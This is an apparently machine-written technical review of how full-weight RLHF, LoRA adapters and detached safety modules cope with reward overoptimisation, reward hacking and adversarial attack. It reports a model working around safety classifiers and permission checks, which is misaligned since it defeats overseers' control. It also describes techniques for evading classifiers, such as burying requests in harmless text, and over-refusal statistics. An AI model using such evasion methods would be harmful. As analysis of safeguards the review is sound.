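A better reward model helped both methods. Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to less overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the labels hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times made no difference. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both reached their peak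 gold score at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. They ran all their other PPO experiments without a KL penalty, which matters for the claims about LoRA below.

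Two kinds of error explain the curves. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, selecting for a high score partly selects for noise that raises the score. With true quality $X$ and noise $Z$, both normally distributed, each extra point of proxy score yields $\mathrm{Var}(X)/(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$ points of true quality. If the noise has half the variance of the quality, three points of proxy score yield two points of true quality. True quality never falls in this case. It can fall only if the proxy is wrong about unusual answers. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

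Fresh comparisons of the policy's new answers can correct the second kind of error. Under the researchers' simplifying assumptions, splitting a run into $k$ rounds and training a new reward model for each adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score. They didn't test this, and their gold model also doesn't capture any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

### How much data the optimisation can bear

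Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of preference data behind its reward. In their model, possible answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the system learns about them only from $M$ comparisons. If $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

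$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit is fairly tight. A perfect judge choosing the best of 16 answers would gain about 1.77 standard deviations on average, compared with a bound of 1.92 at 1.8 nats. The second limit grows very slowly, by less than 40% when $pM$ rises from a thousand to a million. When the comparisons are the limiting factor, a larger KL budget can't increase the maximum gain and only makes overoptimisation more likely. Ten times as much data justifies increasing the budget by about 2.3 nats.

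The bound applies to any method of using the comparisons, so in this model it holds for both adapters and detached modules. However, the model is very simplified. Real reward models generalise between similar answers, and this model represents that ability only through the single number $p$.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the diminishing returns are clear. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a frozen model and didn't train a policy, so the result applies most directly to systems that leave the model unchanged.

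### Steering a frozen model with a reward

Best-of-n can reduce true quality at quite small values of $n$ if the answers with the highest proxy scores are bad enough. Suppose an answer's true quality equals $u$, its proxy-score rank scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% by proxy score are exploits worth nothing. The expected quality is then $\frac{n}{n+1}0.95^{\,n+1}$. It rises from 0.45 with one answer to 0.62 with four, then drops to 0.39 with 16 and below 0.04 with 64. The drop occurs because larger samples are more likely to include an exploit, and best-of-n always selects an exploit whenever the sample contains one.

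*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that a curve like this, of true reward against $n$, has at most one turning point, which makes the best $n$ easier to find. As $n$ grows, true reward may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but the theorem does not establish this.

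One suggestion is to hedge by not always taking the top-scoring answer. Soft best-of-n picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, so a low $\lambda$ makes the choice more random. Another version draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, this second method comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal RLHF policy with the same expected reward. A frozen model can thus imitate RLHF very closely, and it then depends on the reward in the same way. Choosing how much to hedge also requires collecting a sample of answers with true scores.

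*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes a more pessimistic approach, on the theory that reward models fail mainly on answers unlike those they were trained on. In its experiments, ordinary best-of-n got better and then worse as $n$ increased, while the cautious version kept improving.

Steering during generation adds another source of error, because the reward model has to score unfinished text. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which covers models that describe pictures, notes that a better answer can get a lower score because it stops mid-word. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* finds that existing reward models don't suit token-by-token use, and proposes one trained for that purpose. A reward can therefore be good enough for RLHF, which scores whole answers, but unsuitable for a module that works on tokens.

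Steering also needs something like the KL penalty. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) warns that searching only for the highest reward can produce unnatural text that the frozen model would hardly ever write. Its method tries to balance the reward against the model's own probabilities, which is also the RLHF objective.

The frozen model is easier to correct if the reward turns out to favour bad answers. Its owner can lower $n$ or the steering strength with immediate effect, whereas the owner of a trained policy has to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

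### Does LoRA protect against a bad reward?

This idea comes largely from Simeng Sun, Dhawal Gupta and Mohit Iyyer, in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They took AlpacaFarm's supervised model and reward model, both based on LLaMA 7B, and ran PPO through rank-8 adapters in the attention layers. The reward model had been trained on human preferences, so this was RLHF. They compared the result with AlpacaFarm's published model, which its developers had trained using PPO on all the weights.

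The table shows win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions, as judged by other language models. The last two columns come from a separate test in which each model wrote biographies of 183 people. Factual precision is the share of individual claims that were true.

| Training | KL penalty | Win rate | Factual precision | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
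| Supervised only | – | 37.0% | 39.7% | 19.3 |
| PPO, all weights | Yes | 46.7% | 34.5% | 37.1 |
| PPO, LoRA | Yes | 47.5% | 39.4% | 26.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | Jensen–Shannon instead | 49.8% | 38.2% | 30.7 |
| PPO, LoRA | None | 48.2% | 38.4% | 33.9 |

Removing the KL penalty didn't lower LoRA's win rate, and replacing it with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, gave the best win rate. LoRA also lost less factual precision than full training. Part of that difference may be due to length, since the fully trained model made more claims and so had more chances to be wrong. But LoRA without a penalty made nearly as many claims and was still almost four points more accurate.

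Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself acts as a regulariser, because most of the weights are frozen. They present this as a hypothesis. Testing it would have meant training all the weights without the KL penalty, which required eight GPUs, and they had two. Their comparison with the published model wasn't fully controlled, because that model had trained for the equivalent of 40 of their steps, while they report LoRA's results after 100.

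Gao and colleagues' experiments make the hypothesis less convincing. Their PPO runs without a KL penalty also improved for a while before the gold score fell. A short LoRA run that does well without the penalty may have stopped before its gold score would have started to fall.

Results with LoRA show the same reversal. Win rates were highest when the policy's KL divergence was 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats over a 200-token answer, and dropped significantly beyond that. After 180 steps, the divergence was six times as high without a KL penalty as with the standard one. So training a rank-8 adapter could move the policy far enough to overoptimise, and the researchers recommend stopping early.

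### Full training without the penalty

Three years later, a workshop paper included the kind of control that had been missing. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-1B on school mathematics with GRPO, using full fine-tuning and a rank-16 adapter, each with and without a KL penalty. The reward was not learned, but was based on checks of the answers' format and correctness.

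Full training ended with a reward of 3.0 with the penalty, but its reward fell to zero without it. LoRA ended just below 4.0 either way, and its policy's KL divergence from the starting model was at most a tenth of the fully trained policy's. For LoRA, the choice of adapter mattered much more than the penalty.

This is good evidence that LoRA can make a run more stable, at least at these settings, but it is little evidence about how LoRA copes with bad rewards. In overoptimisation the measured reward rises while true quality falls, whereas here the measured reward collapsed. The researchers also used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ throughout. If LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full training, as Thinking Machines found, the fully trained policy took relatively large steps. Full training did worse than LoRA even with the penalty, which suggests that the rate didn't suit it.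 A lower rate might have prevented the collapse without any adapter.

Rottman and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a LoRA policy can drift. For a one-layer network it has the form

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\mu(r)\,e^{\mu(r)},\qquad \mu(r)=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\lVert B_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta A\rVert+\lVert A_0\rVert\,\lVert\Delta B\rVert\big)$$

where $r$ is the rank, $k$ is the size of the layer's input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's initial matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes from training. A higher rank allows more drift. The researchers offer this as intuition only, and rightly so, since the derivation assumes that both matrices start out random, while LoRA normally starts $B$ at zero. The experiments did show the predicted pattern. On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, adapters of rank 64 and above drifted about ten times as far as those of rank 16 and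 below.

Average accuracy on mathematics was nearly the same with and without the penalty. The largest difference was 1.5 points, in favour of dropping it. The researchers put the time saved at roughly 7 to 20%, but these figures match the average minutes saved in their tables, and the actual percentages are about 5 to 11%. These results all come from one random seed and runs of 300 steps.

Other work also finds that LoRA changes models less. In the runs that *What Broke & Why* describes, LoRA moved the weights about a seventh as far as full training did and left the token embedding and output layers unchanged. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites findings that LoRA also changes token probabilities less in supervised training, along with evidence that it is more sensitive to the learning rate. But smaller changes don't guarantee good behaviour, because, as Gao and colleagues note,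 a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. A rank-1 adapter may be enough to produce flattery if the reward model overrates it.

### Collapse at high rank

Kazakov and Javat found that a high-rank adapter can do much worse than full training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and no KL penalty, and accuracy on hard mathematics fell from 73.1% at rank 64 to 4.7% at rank 128. Full training scored 77.3% with the same seed. This result might seem surprising if a low rank stabilises training, because full training has no rank limit.

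They then tried larger batches, in case noisy updates were to blame. Each run made one pass through the data, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

| LoRA rank | Batch of 64, 674 updates | Batch of 128, 337 updates | Batch of 256, 168 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

With larger batches, results got worse and rank 64 failed too. A second seed gave almost the same results at rank 64. Sampling 16 answers per problem instead of 8 raised the rank-256 score to only 6.6%.

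It is unclear why the high-rank adapters failed. In their abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kazakov and Javat say that high-rank adapters satisfy a sparse reward through degenerate solutions without coherent reasoning. That would make the reward the problem, and the reward did leave room for such solutions, because a wrong answer in the right format could earn 0.75 points and a correct one 1.75. But in the full paper they are more cautious and attribute the failure to a combination of rank, batch size, number of updates, learning rate and the form of the adapter.

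Another possible explanation is slow learning. At the largest batch size, the high-rank runs never started to improve, while rank 8 was still improving when the data ran out. The researchers kept $\alpha$ at 32 and the learning rate at $10^{-5}$ for every rank, and kalomaze had found that higher-rank adapters learn more slowly under the same scaling rule. That would explain why rank 64 also failed when the number of updates was cut, but not why DoRA reached 75.0% at rank 64. QuanTA, an adapter that builds its change from a network of small tensors, still reached 65.8% with only 168 updates. Accuracy plots look the same whether a policy has learned nothing or only the format, so the two parts of the reward need separate plots.

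Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same base model, so rank 128 isn't a general threshold for collapse. For RLHF, the result is mainly a reason to tune carefully. A learned reward gives every answer a graded score, so training may get started more easily than with a correctness reward that is nearly always zero.

### When the reward improves

An adapter that barely responds to a bad reward might also barely respond to a good one. This may explain why better rewards helped full training but not LoRA in *Judging the Judges*. The researchers see the tendency of LoRA-trained models to write shorter answers as useful when a policy has learned to earn reward through length. Shorter answers do help if the reward overrates long ones, but a lower learning rate or stopping training earlier might achieve the same.

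The choice of reward affected scores much more than the choice between full training and LoRA. When judge models compared two answers directly instead of using a rubric, the trained policies scored from 0.172 to 0.312, depending on the judge and its instructions. The largest gap between full training and LoRA was 0.035. A developer who doubts the reward should probably fix it before deciding which parameters to train.

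### Modules that learn from examples

IPA, the separate module that Lu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, depends on its reward just as an RLHF policy does. The classifier that supplied its reward also produced its main test scores, so those scores couldn't have revealed overoptimisation.

Aligner has no explicit reward, because it learns to reproduce written corrections. It still learns the flaws in those corrections, but is less likely to amplify them. Suppose that 5% of the corrections end with a pointless compliment. A corrector that learns its data well will add one to about 5% of its answers. If 5% of a policy's answers have the compliment before RLHF and the reward model overrates those answers by one point, the ideal RLHF policy multiplies their odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. This raises their share to 28% at $\beta=0.5$ and to 99.9% at $\beta=0.1$.

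The drawback of imitation is that it doesn't search for anything better than its examples, so the module is only as good as the people or models that wrote them.

Modules trained on preference pairs fall between these cases. DPO has no separate reward model, but its loss contains an implicit reward that a policy can also overoptimise. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rafailov and others that found the same rise and fall in such methods. Zhu and colleagues' adjustable layer behaved similarly, since turning it up past half strength improved single replies but made second replies worse.

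Random errors in preference data usually do less harm than a shared bias, because they tend to cancel out. In one of Aouad and colleagues' tests, the benefit of extra data followed roughly the same curve even after random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But if most labellers prefer confident answers whether or not they are true, a model trained on more of their comparisons will only learn that bias more precisely. Full-weight RLHF, adapter RLHF and a module trained on the same pairs would all learn it. The choice of dataset can also change how large a method's advantage looks. Aligner's lead over RLHF in helpfulness, for example, ranged from 8.7% to 25.5% depending on the dataset.

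### Ensembles of reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score very differently. Suppose three models score a plain answer 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and a strange one 4.0, 3.8 and −1.0. The strange answer has the higher average, 2.27, but a system that ranks answers by their lowest score would choose the plain one. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average.

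LoRA reduces the memory needed for an ensemble of reward models. Five separate reward models with 7 billion parameters each take 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter, while one frozen backbone with five adapters, each 1% of its size, takes 14.7 GB. Sidahmed and colleagues found LoRA reward models about as accurate as those with all their weights trained. Making ensembles smaller may be the most useful way adapters can help with a bad reward, and it works just as well when all the policy's weights are trained or when the ensemble only picks among a frozen model's answers.

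However, an ensemble helps only if its models make different mistakes. Adapters on one backbone share its errors, and if they learn from the same comparisons, they also share the labellers' biases. They may then agree confidently on a bad answer. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies in which ensembles helped, though according to the title of one, by Eisenstein and others, ensembles do not eliminate reward hacking. Fully separate models, or adapters trained on different labellers' comparisons, might disagree more usefully but would require more resources.

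### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody seems to have optimised the same flawed, learned reward with full training, an adapter and a detached module, and compared the true quality of the results. Gao and colleagues' design could be extended to make this comparison. A large gold reward model would label the data, and researchers would train proxy rewards on, say, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 comparisons, so that they knew which proxies were worse. Starting from the same supervised model, they would use PPO to train all the weights, adapters of rank 8 and rank 64, or an outside module like IPA, each with and without a KL penalty. Best-of-n on the frozen model would be the baseline. They would also train a corrector on the preferred answers to see how imitation performs with the same data.

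Each method would need its own learning-rate search, and it would need several seeds because Kazakov and Javat's scores for a single method varied by more than 20 points between seeds. The researchers would save checkpoints well past the peak and plot gold score against proxy score rather than KL, which isn't comparable between methods. If a run's proxy score collapsed, they would count it separately as a stability failure.

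If LoRA protects against a bad reward, its gold score should be higher than full training's at the same proxy score, and the advantage should be largest with the worst proxy. If LoRA only changes the model more slowly, the two methods will have the same gold score at each proxy score, and stopping full training earlier would give the same protection. Human judges should then compare the best checkpoints from each method, because the gold model also has flaws.

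## How well each approach holds up under adversarial use

Adversaries look for weaknesses deliberately, unlike overoptimisation, which exploits errors in a reward by accident. Their options depend mainly on their access to the model. Most people can only send prompts to a model on someone else's server. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also supply training examples, but the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, has the weights.

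Some forms of alignment are much easier to remove than others, so it matters whether an attacker has the model's weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computer and leave out a separate adapter or detached module. Users of a provider's server can't do that, because the provider controls what every answer passes through. The same module can therefore be a strong safeguard for a company that sells access to its model and almost no safeguard for one that publishes its weights.

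| Approach | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-weight RLHF | Always in force | Customer's training can weaken it | Comes with the model |
| Merged adapter | Always in force | Customer's training can weaken it | Comes with the model |
| Separate adapter | In force if the server loads it | Provider can keep it fixed, but customer's training may offset it | Easy to leave out |
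| Detached module | In force if the server runs it | Customer's training doesn't change it | Easy to leave out |

Advocates of detached modules can reply that alignment trained into the weights isn't permanent either, because people who have the weights can undo it with further training, though leaving out a module is easier. Trained-in alignment also protects little if the developer publishes the pretrained model alongside the aligned one, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 8B, since anyone can download the pretrained version instead.

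### When the adversary has only prompts

A merged adapter and a separate one produce the same answers, apart from rounding, so neither gives safer answers as long as the server always loads the separate one. It is less clear whether adapter RLHF resists attacks as well as full-weight RLHF does. In Google's comparison, the two were about equally harmless, but the prompts came from a fixed dataset and weren't designed to defeat the trained models.

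There is more direct evidence on detached modules. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested AlignBeam, in which a small aligned model guides the first few tokens of a frozen model's answer. The guide was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters. For each token $v$ among the guide's 50 most probable, the system computes

$$f(v)=\alpha\,p_{\text{guide}}(v)+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{frozen}}(v)$$

and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the frozen model gives the opening "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and "I" (as in "I can't help with that") 0.05, while the guide gives them 0.02 and 0.85. With $\alpha=0.5$, the scores become 0.36 and 0.45, so the refusal is now more likely.

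The two models may divide text into different tokens, so the system converts each of the guide's tokens to text and then to the frozen model's tokens. The models therefore don't need a shared vocabulary, as they would with other token-level modules, although about 12% of the guide's tokens have no single equivalent when the models come from different families. By default, the system starts three answers, mixes the two models' probabilities for the first six tokens of each, and lets the frozen model finish them alone. A small judge model then picks the safest answer.

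The table shows refusal rates for the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The last row covers harmless prompts that look harmful, so a lower rate is better there.

| Prompts | No guide | Unaligned guide | Aligned guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, direct harmful requests | 17.5% | 69.4% | 94.4% |
| HarmBench, standard | 15.0% | 52.1% | 79.6% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1% | 38.7% | 79.0% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9% | 35.2% | 61.4% |
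| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless | 11.0% | 25.4% | 22.3% |

Replacing AlignBeam's aligned guide with its pretrained version cut refusals on AdvBench from 94.4% to 69.4%, so the guide's alignment training accounts for only 25 of the 77 points that AlignBeam added. The pretrained guide had likely already learned to refuse, which would explain the rest better than the search over several answers that Chawla and colleagues credit. A related pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base, refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests without any guide. In another of Chawla and colleagues' tests, the search raised refusals only to 30.4% when the system mixed no further tokens.

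AlignBeam also doubled refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. On XSTest, refusals rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, though some may have been correct because XSTest mixes harmless and harmful prompts. The refusal rate depends heavily on the guide. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the system refused 62.8% of OR-Bench-Hard with a half-billion-parameter guide and 41.1% with a 7-billion-parameter guide.

The default setting took about five times as long per answer as the frozen model alone. Chawla and colleagues report that school mathematics scores fell by only 0.4 points, but they measured this in a mode that uses less compute, with one answer, no judge and more permissive instructions for the guide, so the result doesn't show how much the safer setting reduces ability.

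AlignBeam's main weakness was against WildJailbreak, a collection of longer prompts that disguise the request. Refusals rose only from 13.3% to 19.7%, probably because the frozen model writes everything after the sixth token by itself. The researchers tested no attacks designed to defeat AlignBeam and no conversations of more than one turn, so even the high refusal rates were measured on familiar prompts rather than against a determined adversary.

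### Comparing defences on one base model

These refusal rates count answers that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry". A model can apologise and then comply, or refuse without using any of these phrases. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the guide, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell to 7.1%, although a judge model rated 99.6% of the answers harmless.

The table roughly compares several defences on Llama 3.1 8B by the share of responses that the judge rated safe. The Instruct version is Meta's own aligned model, and Llama Guard is a classifier that blocks either prompts or answers.

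| System | AdvBench | HarmBench, standard | HarmBench, contextual | Sorry-Bench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 52.5% | 49.1% | 53.2% | 34.9% | 21.5% |
| Pretrained + AlignBeam | 98.3% | 91.6% | 80.7% | 74.3% | 30.1% |
| Pretrained + Llama Guard on prompts | 100.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 89.8% | – |
| Pretrained + Llama Guard on answers | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 88.9% | – |
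| Instruct version | 99.8% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 83.6% | 62.2% |
| Instruct + AlignBeam | 99.6% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 86.1% | 52.0% |

The pretrained model passes about half of AdvBench, partly because it often writes nonsense, which the judge rightly scores as harmless. AlignBeam's gain by this measure is therefore 46 points instead of 77. Chawla and colleagues call the 77-point figure a lower bound on the true safety gain, but it overstates how many harmful answers the system prevented.

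Meta's training beat AlignBeam by 18 points on contextual HarmBench and 32 on WildJailbreak, where the prompts required more attention to context. Adding AlignBeam to the Instruct version cut its WildJailbreak score by ten points. A guide that helps an unaligned model can evidently interfere with a better-aligned one, much as a small corrector made a good model's answers worse.

Llama Guard did about as well as Meta's training on the direct requests, but refused about 34.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. These results are not a controlled comparison of RLHF and a module, since Meta trained the Instruct version with its own data and much more effort. They do show that a detached module can stop most familiar harmful requests to a model with little alignment of its own.

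### Copying alignment from another model

Developers can also copy part of an aligned model's weights into a less aligned model from the same family. In *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called DAPA, which copies gate layers, the parts of each MLP that control how much of a signal passes through. To choose which layers to copy, DAPA splits them into groups and tests whether copying any one group makes the model respond acceptably to a few harmful questions. If so, it splits that group again. Otherwise, it tries removing groups or making smaller ones.

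The method changed an average of 6.26% of the parameters in 17 models. Although it is called "plug-and-play", it produces a single altered model rather than a separate module. An adversary limited to prompts can't bypass the change, and one with access to the weights can't remove it just by leaving out a file.

Luo and colleagues compared DAPA with conventional alignment on 128 AdvBench requests. They counted a response as a successful defence if it refused the request or answered ethically. The last column gives the results when every method had one hour on a single A100 GPU. The GPU-hours are the reported training times multiplied by the number of GPUs.

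| Method | Successful defences | GPU-hours | With one GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new alignment | 34.4% | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.7% | about 19 | 40.1% |
| DPO | 50.7% | 36 | 45.2% |
| RLHF | 54.5% | 72 | 43.4% |
| DAPA | 48.8% | under 1 | 48.8% |

With enough computation, RLHF beat DAPA on all 17 models. DAPA achieved about 72% of RLHF's average improvement with a small fraction of the computation, not counting the computation used to align the model it copied from. DAPA did best when computation was scarce.

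These baselines are far weaker than what well-resourced developers achieve. The models still failed on 45.5% of the requests after RLHF, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed on 0.2% of AdvBench in tests by Chawla and colleagues, which used a different judge. The comparison is therefore better evidence about repairs made with few resources than about the best protection RLHF can provide.

DAPA's largest gain is suspect. It raised Gemma 2B's defence rate from 22% to 73%, but the model's score on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 24.8%, about what guessing would give. Its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, tripled. A model that has lost this much ability may give fewer harmful answers only because it gives fewer competent ones. Most of the other models lost much less. DAPA also lowered the success rates of three kinds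 of automated attack on Llama 2 models by about 10 to 17 percentage points, but the researchers didn't run those attacks against the RLHF and DPO versions.

### Classifiers on the provider's server

Anthropic has tested a different kind of detached module much more heavily. Its Constitutional Classifiers block dangerous exchanges instead of correcting them, mainly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier screened the prompt and another screened the answer as the model generated it. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so it could revise the list and generate new training data when threats changed.

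According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), that system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Its two classifiers each checked only part of the exchange. Later testing showed that attackers could exploit this by hiding a request among harmless text, or by having the model phrase its answer so that it looked innocent without the prompt. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the prompt, but this required 50% more computation than the previous system.

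They then reduced the cost with two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first stage never refuses anyone by itself, so it can afford many false alarms. In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, which reads the internal activations that the protected model has already computed:

$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$ from every layer, and $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. For a model such as Google's Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

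Training the probe is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. A dangerous exchange usually opens harmlessly, but an ordinary loss would teach the probe to suspect that opening too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. With $\tau=1$ and only two positions, scored −3 and 2, the first gets 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can thus treat a harmless opening as harmless at little cost. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises a confident false alarm.

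People tested each system by trying to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Compute is relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to the protected model.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused | Relative compute |
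|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

If the previous generation added 23% to the cost of running the model, as the published 2025 system did, the latest generation would add only about 0.8%. It refuses about one query in 2,000. That rate isn't comparable with AlignBeam's 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard, because the benchmark's prompts were chosen to look dangerous, and most production queries don't look dangerous.

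The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation, which is stronger evidence of an improvement. But the questions, payments to testers and protected models also changed between some tests.

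In 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found an attack on the latest system that worked on all eight questions. Nobody had found one for the earlier two-stage system either, until experts outside the paid testing programme did so with considerable effort and automated tools. But even successful attacks may produce poor answers. Two methods of evading the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

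These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own product, and they cover a few subjects where the company knows fairly precisely what it wants to block. They don't show whether a classifier could make a model kinder or more honest. A developer who wanted those traits would still need RLHF or a module that changes answers instead of blocking them.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic now sells access to one model under two sets of restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, says the two have identical weights. Fable is available to the public, with safeguards against high-risk uses in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way.

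Fable's cyber safeguards use the two-stage design. A probe checks all traffic, and a separate classifier helps decide whether to block any exchange that the probe flags. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers the blocked requests. This makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a weaker model. It also means that Fable does about as well as Opus 4.8 on the cyber tests, even though the underlying model can do much better.

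A safeguard outside the model lets Anthropic give a vetted customer more access without training another model, and tighten or loosen the restrictions without changing the weights. A separate adapter could also offer two levels of access, but a single fully trained model would have to learn to tell vetted users from everyone else.

The restrictions still block some legitimate work. Anthropic expects Fable 5.1 to produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5. It chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks. The company reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 and says the safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to bypass.

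The classifiers protect against misuse only while Anthropic keeps control of the weights. A stolen copy would come without them, giving the thief the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. The copy would still have any harmlessness training in the weights, but that training is imperfect. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the safety instructions on Anthropic's website improved its behaviour. Anthropic therefore relies on several layers of protection, of which the classifiers are the easiest to adjust.

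The model itself can be the adversary. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks while trying to finish a user's task. A module outside the model helps in such cases only if the model can't control whether the module runs.

### When the adversary can fine-tune

A customer can unintentionally weaken a model's alignment by fine-tuning it. Luo and colleagues use the term "shadow alignment" for the loss of safety that can follow ordinary fine-tuning. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of harmless training data was enough to reduce refusals. A provider therefore can't rely only on screening out malicious customers or dangerous training data.

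One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which Qi and others argue in a 2025 paper cited by Chawla and colleagues. If so, a small change may be enough to undo it. AlignBeam provides some support for this idea. Guiding three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%, and guiding 20 raised them only to 97.3%.

The phrase count exaggerates the effect, though, because an answer that opens with an apology counts as a refusal no matter what follows. When AlignBeam guided only the first six tokens of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model, the model sometimes refused and then gave the harmful answer. The researchers had to guide 20 tokens, which reduced but didn't eliminate the problem.

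Researchers tested how fine-tuning affects an aligned model's safety. They trained a rank-6 LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on wealth management data, then compared a judge's safety scores.

| Prompts | Instruct version | After LoRA training | LoRA version with AlignBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 99.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 98.4% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
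| Sorry-Bench | 83.6% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

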